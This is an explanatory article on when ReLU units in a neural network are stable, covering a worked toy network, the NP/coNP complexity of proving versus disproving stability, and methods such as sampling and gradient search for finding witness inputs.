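# Disproving and proving that a neural network unit is stable: why one pair of inputs can be easier to find than a guarantee for all inputs

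## What is a stable unit, and what would show that a unit is not stable?

An artificial neural network is a function made of many small functions, called units (or often "neurons"), arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a bias, and passes the sum, y, through a simple nonlinear function. The weights and bias are numbers fixed by training. A common choice of nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, y), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

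A ReLU unit is active when its sum is positive and inactive when its sum is negative. Some units in a trained network are stable, meaning that they stay active, or stay inactive, for every input the network is allowed to receive. To show that a unit is not stable, it is enough to find one allowed input that makes it active and another that makes it inactive, and anyone can check the pair by running the network on both. Showing that a unit is stable requires an argument that covers all allowed inputs, and there are usually infinitely many. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes this asymmetry and uses it in an algorithm that shrinks a network without changing what it computes.

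### Definitions

A unit's pre-activation is the weighted sum y = w · x + b, where w is the list of weights, x is the list of outputs from the previous layer, and b is the bias. The unit's output is max(0, y). When y = 0, the output is 0 whichever state we assign to the unit, and *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) treats the choice of label as arbitrary. It is convenient to let y = 0 fit both states.

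The input domain is the set of inputs that a claim covers. For networks that take images from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Serra and colleagues define the domain as every combination of pixel values between 0 and 1. Most of these combinations look like static rather than digits, but a claim about the domain covers them too.

Once the domain is fixed, each unit falls into one of the classes that Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, read off from the largest and smallest values of the pre-activation:

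- stably inactive: y ≤ 0 for every input in the domain;
- stably active: y ≥ 0 for every input in the domain;
- unstable: y > 0 for some input in the domain and y < 0 for some other.

A unit is stable if either of two universal claims about it is true, "never active" or "never inactive". Disproving stability means refuting both claims, which takes one input with y > 0 to refute "never active" and another with y < 0 to refute "never inactive". Together, these inputs form a witness pair. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, define an unstable ReLU in much the same way, as one whose pre-activation has different signs for two slightly altered versions of an image.

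Whether a unit is stable depends on the domain of valid inputs. For a first-layer unit with at least one nonzero weight, the equation w · x + b = 0 divides the space of all inputs into two halves, and the unit is active in one and inactive in the other. Every such unit is therefore unstable over the whole space, but it is stable over the domain if all valid inputs lie on one side. For example, the pre-activation x1 + x2 + 1 is negative at (−2, 0), but it is always at least 1 if both inputs must lie between 0 and 1. Stability is harder to determine in deeper layers, as Serra and colleagues point out, because a unit there receives only the combinations of values that earlier layers can produce from valid inputs, and these rarely form a simple box.

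Lahav and Katz (2021) showed how much the input domain matters in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*. They worked with ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Over the full input domain, they could prove that 4.2% of the units were stable. They then divided the domain into 32,768 equal boxes and ran their complete procedure on 50 boxes picked at random. Within a single box, 70.2% of the units were stable on average. It therefore makes little sense to call a unit stable without specifying the input domain. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) defines stability relative to the inputs that a given specification allows, and adds that a unit may be stable on only some of them.

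*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses a looser notion, calling a unit "almost stable" if its state is the same on nearly all of a batch of sampled inputs, for example at least 99% of them. This sample statistic helps to pick out candidates, and the paper computes rigorous bounds on the pre-activations separately.

### A small network to work with

Let x1 and x2 be two inputs, each between 0 and 1, so that the input domain is the unit square. The first layer has three units:

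- a = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- b = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- c = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The second layer also has three, with these pre-activations:

- U = a + b − 1.5
- V = a + b − 0.9
- W = a + c − 1.2

U, V and W stand for both the units and their pre-activations. Here are their values at the corners and centre of the square.

| Input (x1, x2) | a | b | c | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
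| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

V is unstable because it is inactive at one input and active at another. At (0, 0) the first-layer outputs are all 0, so V = −0.9 and the unit is inactive. At (1, 0) the difference x1 − x2 is 1, so a = 1 while b and c are 0, which gives V = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and makes the unit active. No other input can change this result, and a reader can check it in a minute by redoing the sums.

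U and W are negative in every row of the table. Both are stably inactive, because they are never active anywhere on the square, but no number of rows could prove this, since W could be positive in a small patch between the listed points. V is positive only where x1 and x2 differ by more than 0.9, which happens in two small triangles at opposite corners that together cover 1% of the square. That makes V unstable, even though it is inactive on the other 99%. If the table had listed only (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), V would have looked as stable as U.

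The same network shows both effects of the domain. If the inputs can range up to 2 instead of 1, the point (2, 0) gives a = 2 and c = 1. Then U = 0.5 and W = 1.8, so both units now have a witness pair. If the inputs are instead limited to between 0 and 0.5, x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.5, so V never exceeds −0.4 and becomes stably inactive. Earlier layers also restrict the values that reach a unit. For example, a = 1 and b = 1 together would make U positive, but no input in the square produces that combination.

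### Why anyone wants to know

One reason is that deleting stably inactive units makes the network smaller. Such a unit contributes 0 to everything after it, so a program can delete it without changing the function the network computes on the domain. Suppose the example network's output is 2·ReLU(U) + 3·ReLU(V) − ReLU(W). Since U and W are never active, the output equals 3·ReLU(V) on the whole square. The program can delete U and W, and also c, which fed only W, leaving three of the six hidden units.

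A stably active unit passes on its weighted sum, but it can still be redundant if the next layer can compute that sum from other units' outputs. For example, the weighted sums in p = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) and q = ReLU(2x1 + 2x2) are never negative on the same square, so q = 2p − 2 there, and a later layer can use 2p − 2 in place of q. Serra and colleagues prove the general version. If the weight lists of the stably active units in a layer span only r independent directions, then r of those units suffice and the next layer's weights and biases can absorb the rest. When every unit of a hidden layer is stable, the next layer can absorb the whole layer. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) uses a similar merging step to make networks easier to verify.

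The smaller network gives the same outputs as the original on every input in the domain, so it does not need the retraining that ordinary pruning usually requires. How much can be removed depends heavily on training. In sufficiently large MNIST classifiers trained with a penalty on the size of the weights, Serra and colleagues could remove around 20% of the units and 40% of the connections with no loss of accuracy. Without the penalty, they found almost nothing to remove.

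All of this requires the units to be stable. Deleting V because an unlucky sample never activated it would change the example's output at (1, 0) from 0.3 to 0. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports the opposite mistake, in which wrongly guessing that certain units were always active was the main failure in one of its tasks. At any input where such a unit is inactive, the modified network passes on a negative y instead of 0, and the error grows with the size of y and the weight on the unit's output.

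The other reason to ask about stability is verification, the attempt to prove that a network behaves as it should. If the state of every unit is fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant, and questions about it are easy to answer. But N ReLUs allow up to 2^N patterns of active and inactive units, as Swisa and Katz (2025) note in *Learning to Split*. Many verifiers work through these patterns by case splits. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a split as dividing one problem into two, one where the chosen ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. A unit already known to be stable needs no split. As Xiao and colleagues explain, a network of 1,000 ReLUs of which only 100 need a split will probably be much easier to verify than a network of 200 ReLUs that all need one. In the worst case, the first network has 2^100 patterns to check and the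 second has 2^200.

They also tested the idea by adding a term to the training objective that rewards stable units. This made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the speedup from making the weights sparse. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark named Relusplitter, which rewrites a network into an equivalent one whose formerly stable units are unstable. The property becomes harder to verify even though the function stays the same, which is strong evidence that unstable units themselves account for part of the difficulty.

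### The same question about a whole network

Verification usually means checking whether any allowed input causes a forbidden final output from the network. For an image classifier, the allowed inputs might be all images that differ from a certain photograph by at most a tiny amount in each pixel, and the forbidden outputs those that change the label. For a controller, a forbidden output might be a command that steers one aircraft towards another. In *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) write the general form as the implication that if the input lies in a set X, then the output lies in a set Y.

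Swisa and Katz give a toy example in which a network computes −ReLU(2x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and outputs at or below −0.5 are forbidden. The input (0.3, 0.7) gives −0.6, so it is a witness that settles the question by itself, just as the pair (0, 0) and (1, 0) did for V. If no such input existed, the answer would require a proof covering the whole domain. Specifications in the competition's file format likewise describe what a counterexample would look like, and Ladner and colleagues count a property as proven when a tool shows that no counterexample exists.

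A claim that a unit is stable has the same form, with an inner unit in place of the output. To check whether U is ever active, we cut the example network off at U, treat U's pre-activation as the output, and forbid positive values. Lahav and Katz pose their stability queries this way. They leave out all later layers and the other units in the same layer because these can't affect the unit's pre-activation, so the query is smaller than one about the full network. *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, a 2019 paper, had already used such queries to find units whose output is always 0.

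General-purpose verifiers can check stability with little adaptation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic task of alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading verifier, as proving that F(x) > 0 for all x in a box. Setting F = −U turns this into the claim that U is inactive on the whole square. The one real difference is the number of claims that must be refuted. A single counterexample disproves "F(x) > 0 for all x", but a unit is stable if either of two such claims holds, so disproving stability requires a counterexample to each.

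## Why does one pair of inputs disprove stability while no number of agreeing inputs proves it?

Write y(x) for a unit's pre-activation on the input x, where x can be any input in the domain. The unit is stable if

(for all x, y(x) ≤ 0) or (for all x, y(x) ≥ 0).

Denying an "or" means denying both sides, and one exception is enough to deny a "for all". So the unit is unstable exactly when

(for some x, y(x) > 0) and (for some x′, y(x′) < 0).

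Finding one input with y < 0, or a million of them, leaves undecided whether y is at most 0 for every input.

A finite list of inputs can still be part of a proof if an argument covers the inputs that aren't on the list. In the example network, the first-layer units change state only on the two diagonals of the square, x1 = x2 and x1 + x2 = 1. The diagonals cut the square into four triangles. On each triangle, U, V and W are each a linear function plus a constant, so they take their largest values at corners of the triangle. The corners of these triangles are the corners and centre of the square, which are the five inputs in the earlier table. So U never exceeds −0.5 and W never exceeds −0.2 anywhere in the square, and both are stably inactive.

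This method takes a lot of computation because there can be so many pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of order n^((ℓ−1)d) on the number of pieces for a network with d inputs and ℓ layers, counting the output layer, with at most n units in each hidden layer. This bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

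### What can be checked quickly

Checking a witness pair takes two forward passes, each with about one multiplication and one addition per weight. The check is well within polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. coNP is the class for which every "no" answer has one. A witness pair certifies that a unit is unstable, so "Is this unit unstable?" belongs to NP and "Is this unit stable?" belongs to coNP.

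Membership in NP or coNP only sets an upper limit on how hard a question can be. For a first-layer unit over a box, it is easy either to find a pair that disproves stability or to prove that the unit is stable. To maximise w · x + b, set each input to its upper limit if its weight is positive and to its lower limit if its weight is negative, and do the reverse to minimise it. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies the claim that a certain feature never affects a model's output, which one pair of inputs can also disprove. With continuous inputs, this claim is easy to decide for sums of smooth curves but coNP-complete for sums of small neural networks. The claim has the same logical form in both cases, so the difference in difficulty must come from the functions.

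Researchers usually show that a problem is hard by translating other problems into it. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. The definitions of coNP-hard and coNP-complete are the same, with coNP in place of NP.

### A certificate that is short enough

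Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, stated that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They argued that the problem is in NP because an input can serve as the certificate. One can guess an input, run the network on it, and check that the output is forbidden.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument. The inputs are real numbers, and the argument doesn't limit how many digits a witness might need. If every witness had exponentially many digits, nobody could write one down or check it in polynomial time.

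Their repair uses a different certificate, the on/off pattern of the ReLUs:

1. Guess for each ReLU whether it is active or inactive.
2. Replace an active ReLU by the constraints "sum ≥ 0" and "output = sum", and an inactive one by "sum ≤ 0" and "output = 0".
3. Every constraint is now linear, so the problem is a linear program, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time.

When a is active and b and c are inactive, the constraints are x1 ≥ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 within the unit square, and V becomes x1 − x2 − 0.9. The linear program has a maximum of 0.1 at (1, 0), so this pattern alone shows that V can be active. To show by the same method that U is never active, we would have to show that U stays at or below 0 in all 2^3 = 8 patterns of the first layer.

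Sälzer and Lange conclude that the ReLUs make the problem hard, not the continuum of inputs. If the number of ReLUs is fixed, trying every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs takes polynomial time.

The input is a valid certificate. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, cite the classical result that if a piecewise-linear system of this kind has any witness, it has one with polynomially many digits. If the linear program has a solution in the box, it has one at a corner of the feasible region. The coordinates of that corner solve a system of linear equations built from the network's weights, so their length depends on the length of the weights.

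### How a unit can encode a logic puzzle

NP-completeness also requires NP-hardness, and the proofs of hardness start from 3-SAT. The input to 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", each with three literals, where a literal is a true/false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, translating it into questions about networks shows that those questions are NP-hard.

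Katz and colleagues built small groups of ReLUs that act as NOT, OR and AND when the inputs are 0 or 1. A network also accepts values in between, such as 0.3, so the construction has to exclude them. To force x close to 0 or 1, they added units that compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange noticed that every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement. For example, x = 2ε gives 0. They replaced the expression with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues later published their own repair.

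A more recent encoding, from *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), needs no such filter. It uses four ReLUs per clause and one input between 0 and 1 per variable. A literal for variable x equals x, or 1 − x if it is negated. Three of the ReLUs compute max(0, literal − ½), one for each literal, each with weight 2/3. The fourth computes max(0, average of the three literals − 1/3), with weight −1. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the clause contributes the following amounts.

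| True literals in the clause | Three literal units | Fourth unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

Each satisfied clause adds 1/3 and each unsatisfied one adds nothing. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 (with ½ going up) never lowers the total, so fractional inputs can't exceed the best total from 0/1 inputs. For m clauses, the maximum over the whole cube is therefore (m − u)/3, where u is the fewest clauses an assignment can leave unsatisfied.

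Suppose a second-layer unit takes the total as its weighted sum and has a bias of −(m − ½)/3. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the pre-activation reaches 1/6 at that assignment. If no assignment does, the pre-activation never rises above −1/6. With every input at ½, it is always negative, because the literal units give 0 and each fourth unit subtracts 1/6. The unit is therefore unstable exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, and that assignment and the centre of the cube form a witness pair. Proving the unit stable means proving that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

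Deciding whether a single unit is unstable is thus NP-complete, and deciding whether it is stable is coNP-complete. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* states the hardness as a theorem and gives a shorter proof, which adds a ReLU after a network's output. The old output becomes that ReLU's pre-activation, so any method for checking whether units are stable could also answer questions about whole networks.

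### How special are the hard networks?

The unit in the network above has one hidden layer before it, as U, V and W do. Sälzer and Lange had already proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, for any domain that contains an open set, it is hard to verify that such an output never exceeds a given threshold. So deciding whether a unit is stable is easy in the first layer but can be intractable in the second.

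Restricting the weights doesn't help much either. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard when every weight and bias is limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is NP-complete even with four units per hidden layer and a single input between 0 and 1, provided the network can be deep. The encodings above use at least one input per variable, but this one packs a whole assignment into the base-4 digits of one number, writing 1 for true and 3 for false. "True, false, true" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125. Ordinary binary digits wouldn't work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, and a ReLU network computes a continuous function, which can't jump. With the digits 1 and 3, there is a gap between the numbers that start with 1 and those that start with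 3, and the network's output can change gradually inside it. A separate two-unit-wide part of the network detects inputs that aren't close to a valid code.

With one unit per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the network can only compute a function that never changes direction and has few pieces. The complexity with two or three units per layer is still an open question when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. With four units per layer, deciding whether every input meets the specification is coNP-complete.

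All of these networks are contrived, but weights that line up exactly are not the general explanation for their difficulty. Soltanalian showed this by adding independent random noise to every weight and bias. Even at a fixed noise level of 2^(−11), no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on every such network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. The proof works because the gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas can be made to grow in proportion to the number of clauses, and the total effect of the noise grows no faster. The result doesn't show that trained networks are hard to verify, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that it does.

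Verifying trained networks has been easier in practice than the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks and found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs. If P ≠ NP, NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every network, but a particular network may still be quick to verify.

### Equally hard to decide

In the worst case, disproving stability is no easier than proving it. Any procedure that always correctly decides whether a unit is unstable also decides whether it is stable, with yes and no exchanged, so the two questions have the same worst-case running time. For example, if a search is certain to find a witness pair whenever one exists, then finding none proves that the unit is stable.

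Disproving and proving stability differ in the evidence they require and in when the search can stop. A search for an input that activates V could try (1, 0) first and finish immediately, or it could reach that input last. On U, no order of inputs helps, because no input ends the search early. Good bounds can eliminate many cases at once, but the procedure still has to account for all of them.

A witness pair is always a short proof that a unit is unstable, and some stable units have short proofs too. For example, a and b are never both positive and neither exceeds 1, so a + b ≤ 1 and U ≤ −0.5, which proves that U is stable. But no known form of proof is short for every stable unit. A verifier can record its case splits for another program to check, but the record may be exponentially long.

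Every stable unit has a short proof of its stability only if NP = coNP, because stability is coNP-complete. If all its yes-answers had short certificates, so would those of every problem in coNP. Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof that they differ would also show that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Swapping the yes and no answers of a problem in P gives another problem in P, so if P equaled NP, it would also equal coNP. In early November 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still listed P versus NP as unsolved in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

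The two questions are equally hard only if the search is also finite. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues consider feeding the output of a width-4 network back into it repeatedly, and ask whether some starting point ever reaches a forbidden region. With no limit on the number of rounds, this is undecidable. If the region is reachable, a search that runs long enough will confirm it. If it isn't, no general method is guaranteed to establish that, however long it runs. Disproving the claim that every starting point avoids the region is therefore easier than proving it, not just easier to document.

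### Attacking, certifying and training

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) extends this analysis to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a classifier give a different label. Let ε be the largest change allowed.

| Task | What has to be established | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a given classifier | some input within ε gets a different label | NP-complete |
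| Certify a given classifier | all inputs within ε get the same label | coNP-complete |
| Train a robust classifier | some choice of weights gives all inputs within ε the same label | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

The first two tasks concern opposite answers to the same question, just as instability and stability are opposites. Marro and Lombardi assume that all inputs have the same number of bits, as digital images do, so the earlier problem with endless digits doesn't arise.

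The third task, training a robust network, combines "some" with "all". Σ₂ᴾ is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that begins with P and NP. It contains the problems that a guess-and-check procedure could solve in polynomial time if it could get the answer to any NP question in one step. For training, the guess is a set of weights, and checking it means certifying the resulting classifier, a coNP-complete problem. The result holds even if the classifier has to be robust around only one input. If the levels of the hierarchy are distinct, as most researchers conjecture, training a robust network is strictly harder in the worst case than attacking one.

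Marro and Lombardi prove a gap between attacking a network and building a robust one. For a fixed network, their results give no reason to think that attacking and certifying differ in how hard they are to decide.

They also show that a defender can reverse the order with a method called Counter-Attack, which runs an exact attack on each input as it arrives and rejects the input if any point within ε has a different label. Suppose an attacker has moved a genuine input by at most ε to change its label. The genuine input is within ε of the altered one and has a different label, so the check rejects the altered input. To get through, the attacker has to move further and find a wrongly labelled input for which every point within ε has the same wrong label. Finding such an input is again a problem of "some" followed by "all", and it is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, while running the check is NP-hard.

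This requires the defender to do an NP-hard computation on every input. Marro and Lombardi's measurements suggest that heuristic attacks, which need less computation, come close to the exact answer on small networks, but using them gives up part of the guarantee.

The theorems concern the worst case, so it is uncertain how much of this carries over to practice. Marro and Lombardi point out that their result fits a long record of published defences that other researchers soon broke. But they also list other advantages that attackers have, such as being able to concentrate on one input while the defender must protect many, and the record doesn't show how much of the attackers' success comes from these instead.

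### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness implies that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, but it doesn't determine how much more than polynomial time is necessary. To get sharper lower bounds, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

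The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, part of which the proof checker Lean can verify, as Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it. An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm without human input.

Some lower bounds for network verification relied on the hypothesis. Froese and colleagues, in a version of their paper dated September 2026, used it to argue that enumerating all the linear pieces of a network is essentially the best possible method. For a fixed number of layers, they derived a lower bound of n^(Ω(d)), so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs d. They derived a similar bound in terms of the number of layers when the number of inputs is fixed. Because the hypothesis has been refuted, there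 is currently no proof that enumeration is close to optimal, although the bounds could still be true.

Froese and colleagues also prove, without using the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the verification problems are NP-hard and that they are W[1]-hard or harder with respect to the number of inputs, d. W[1]-hardness is evidence against any algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by some function of d alone. Ruling out such an algorithm requires a different assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis leaves that assumption open but removes one reason to believe it, because the hypothesis would have implied it.

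The new algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't affect the NP-completeness and coNP-completeness results in this section, because they depend on translations between problems. The algorithm is also still far from polynomial. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent proportional to n · log log n / √(log n), and the factor multiplying n tends to zero extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the unknown constant, the factor is still 1 at 65,536 variables and about 0.66 at 2^100 variables. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical SAT solvers.

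A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically give a faster one for networks. Fortnow notes that the 3-SAT result gives no improvement for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. The obvious translation of a ReLU network has the same drawback, since it needs variables for the binary digits of every weighted sum as well as one for the state of each unit.

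## How are witness inputs found?

Checking a witness pair takes two forward passes. To find a pair, most methods run the network on many inputs and record the state of each unit. They take these inputs from existing data, choose them at random, or generate them by following the gradient to raise or lower one unit's pre-activation.

### Inputs already at hand

One forward pass computes the pre-activation of every unit, so each input tests all the units at once. After every pass, a program can record which units were active and which were inactive. A unit that has been seen in both states is unstable, and the two inputs that produced those states are its witness pair.

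One pair of inputs can prove that several units are unstable. In the example network, (1, 0.05) makes a, c and V active and b inactive, while (0, 0.5) does the reverse. Two forward passes therefore prove that four of the six units are unstable. They do not show this for U and W, which are in fact stable.

Serra and colleagues run the whole training set through the network before their solver starts. This took a few seconds in each of their experiments on a GPU, a processor that does many calculations in parallel. On average, it found witness pairs for more than half of the units. The share left without a pair was 31.93% in MNIST classifiers, 40.86% for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 41.98% for CIFAR-100 (100 classes). In MNIST networks with two layers of 100 units, this step made the complete procedure 3.2 times faster at the median.

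Training data covers only a small part of the domain. MNIST digits are surrounded by a black border, so the training images don't show how a unit responds to a bright border, which the domain also allows.

Software testers keep a similar record, called neuron coverage. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, use one mark per unit instead of two, and count a unit as covered once the size of its activation exceeds 0.1 on some input. Their tool reached 100% coverage on a set of traffic-sign classifiers, but this alone doesn't prove that any unit is unstable, since a stably active unit can also be covered.

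### Random inputs

The simplest way to go beyond the data is to draw each input uniformly from its allowed range. V is active on 1% of the square, so n independent samples all miss its active region with probability 0.99^n, which is about 37% for 100 samples. It takes 459 samples to have a 99% chance of finding an active input. In general, if a state occupies a small fraction p of the domain, a 99% chance of seeing it takes about 4.6/p samples. The inactive input in V's witness pair is easy to find because nearly every sample provides one.

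Running a small network 459 times is quick, but p can shrink fast as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a unit is active exactly when each of d inputs is in the top tenth of its range. A random sample then activates it with probability 10^(−d). With two inputs this is 1%, as for V. With five inputs, as in the ACAS Xu networks, it is 1 in 100,000, and a 99% chance of activating the unit at least once requires about 460,000 samples. Ten inputs require about 46 billion samples, and with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image sampling is infeasible.

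If a unit is active on half of the domain, sampling finds both states almost immediately, however many inputs there are. But random sampling rarely produces extreme values, because a weighted sum of many independent inputs tends to average out. Take a first-layer unit whose d weights all have the same size s, some positive and some negative, with every input between 0 and 1. Over uniform samples, its pre-activation has a standard deviation of s√(d/12). Its maximum is ds/2 above the mean, which is √(3d) standard deviations, or about 48 for an MNIST image. Unless the unit switches state fairly close to the mean, random images will only put it in one state.

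Spreading the samples more evenly helps a little. *BoxRL-NNV* (2025) uses Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each input's range into as many slices as there are samples and places one sample in each slice. Each sample is still uniformly distributed individually, so 100 samples would still land in V's active region once on average. The tool uses the samples to choose a promising region, then searches it with a local optimiser.

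Ladner and colleagues describe SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 verification competition, which works in a similar way. It starts from a Sobol sequence, a list of evenly spread points, and refines the inputs with the most extreme outputs. An older tool, from *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021), used its failed tests to choose where to search next, and found violations orders of magnitude faster than the verifiers of the time.

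### Following the gradient

The gradient of a unit's pre-activation lists how fast y changes as each input increases. Software can compute the whole list by working backwards through the network, at a cost similar to that of a forward pass. To search for an active state, we raise the inputs with a positive rate and lower those with a negative rate:

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇y(x)))

Here α is the step size, ∇y(x) is the gradient, and "clip" moves any input outside its allowed range to the nearest limit. To search for an inactive state, we subtract the step instead. This method is projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on classifiers, applied to a unit. PGD developed from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), replacing its one large step with many small ones. A later version, APGD, adjusts the step size during the search.

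The search for an input that activates V starts from (0.6, 0.5) with α = 0.1, and the gradient is (1, −1) at every step.

| Step | Input (x1, x2) | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.5) | −0.8 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.4) | −0.6 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.3) | −0.4 |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.2) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (1, 0.1) | 0 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | 0.1 |

The fifth step would have led to (1.1, 0), and clipping moved the point back to (1, 0). The starting point and end point form a witness pair. Random sampling takes 100 tries on average to find the active half of such a pair.

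The advantage of following the gradient grows with the number of inputs. If the pre-activation of the earlier unit, which needs every input in the top tenth of its range, rises with each input, then following the gradient raises all the inputs together. Ten steps of a tenth of the range bring every input to its maximum from any starting point, whether there are two inputs or 784. Each point along the way also requires a forward pass, so a program can update the marks of all the other units during the search.

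However, the search for V doesn't move if it starts at (0.5, 0.5). Since a + b = |x1 − x2|, V equals |x1 − x2| − 0.9, which is lowest along the whole diagonal x1 = x2. Both a and b have a pre-activation of 0 there, and software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0, so the gradient is (0, 0). Restarting from another point can fix this, and for V any point off the diagonal works.

Small changes to the example network make the search less reliable:

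- **A flat region.** A unit with pre-activation a + c − 0.9 is active near the right-hand edge of the square. In the triangle on the left, a quarter of the square, a and c are both inactive and the gradient is zero everywhere. A search that starts there never moves.
- **A local maximum.** If b had a weight of 0.8 in V instead of 1, a search that starts above the diagonal would climb to (0, 1) and stop at −0.1. The witness at (1, 0) would still exist, but only searches that start below the diagonal would reach it.

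With ten random starts, the chance that all fail is about one in a million in the first case and one in a thousand in the second. In a large network nobody knows these probabilities beforehand, so practical tools use many starts. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) first tries a ten-step PGD attack. If that fails, it runs 128 more in parallel on a GPU, starting from the lower and upper limits of the search box and from uniformly random points between them. The alpha-beta-CROWN verifier also starts PGD from a large batch of inputs and, as Li and colleagues explain, stops as soon as one of them violates the property.

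Interpretability researchers use nearly the same procedure as a witness search, called activation maximisation, to find out what a unit responds to. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes it as adjusting an image until a chosen unit's activation is as large as possible. A witness search has to increase the pre-activation instead of the ReLU's output, because the output is flat at 0 wherever the unit is inactive. It can also stop as soon as the pre-activation is positive.

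For classifiers, it is harder to choose what PGD should maximize. It usually maximizes a loss that grows as the probability of the correct label falls, but *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can lead the search away from a witness. In its example, one altered image lowers the probability of the correct label to 30.25%, but the classifier is still right because the next most likely label has only 20.24%. Another image has a lower loss because the correct label stays at 34.74%, yet it is a witness because a wrong label rises to 57.45%.

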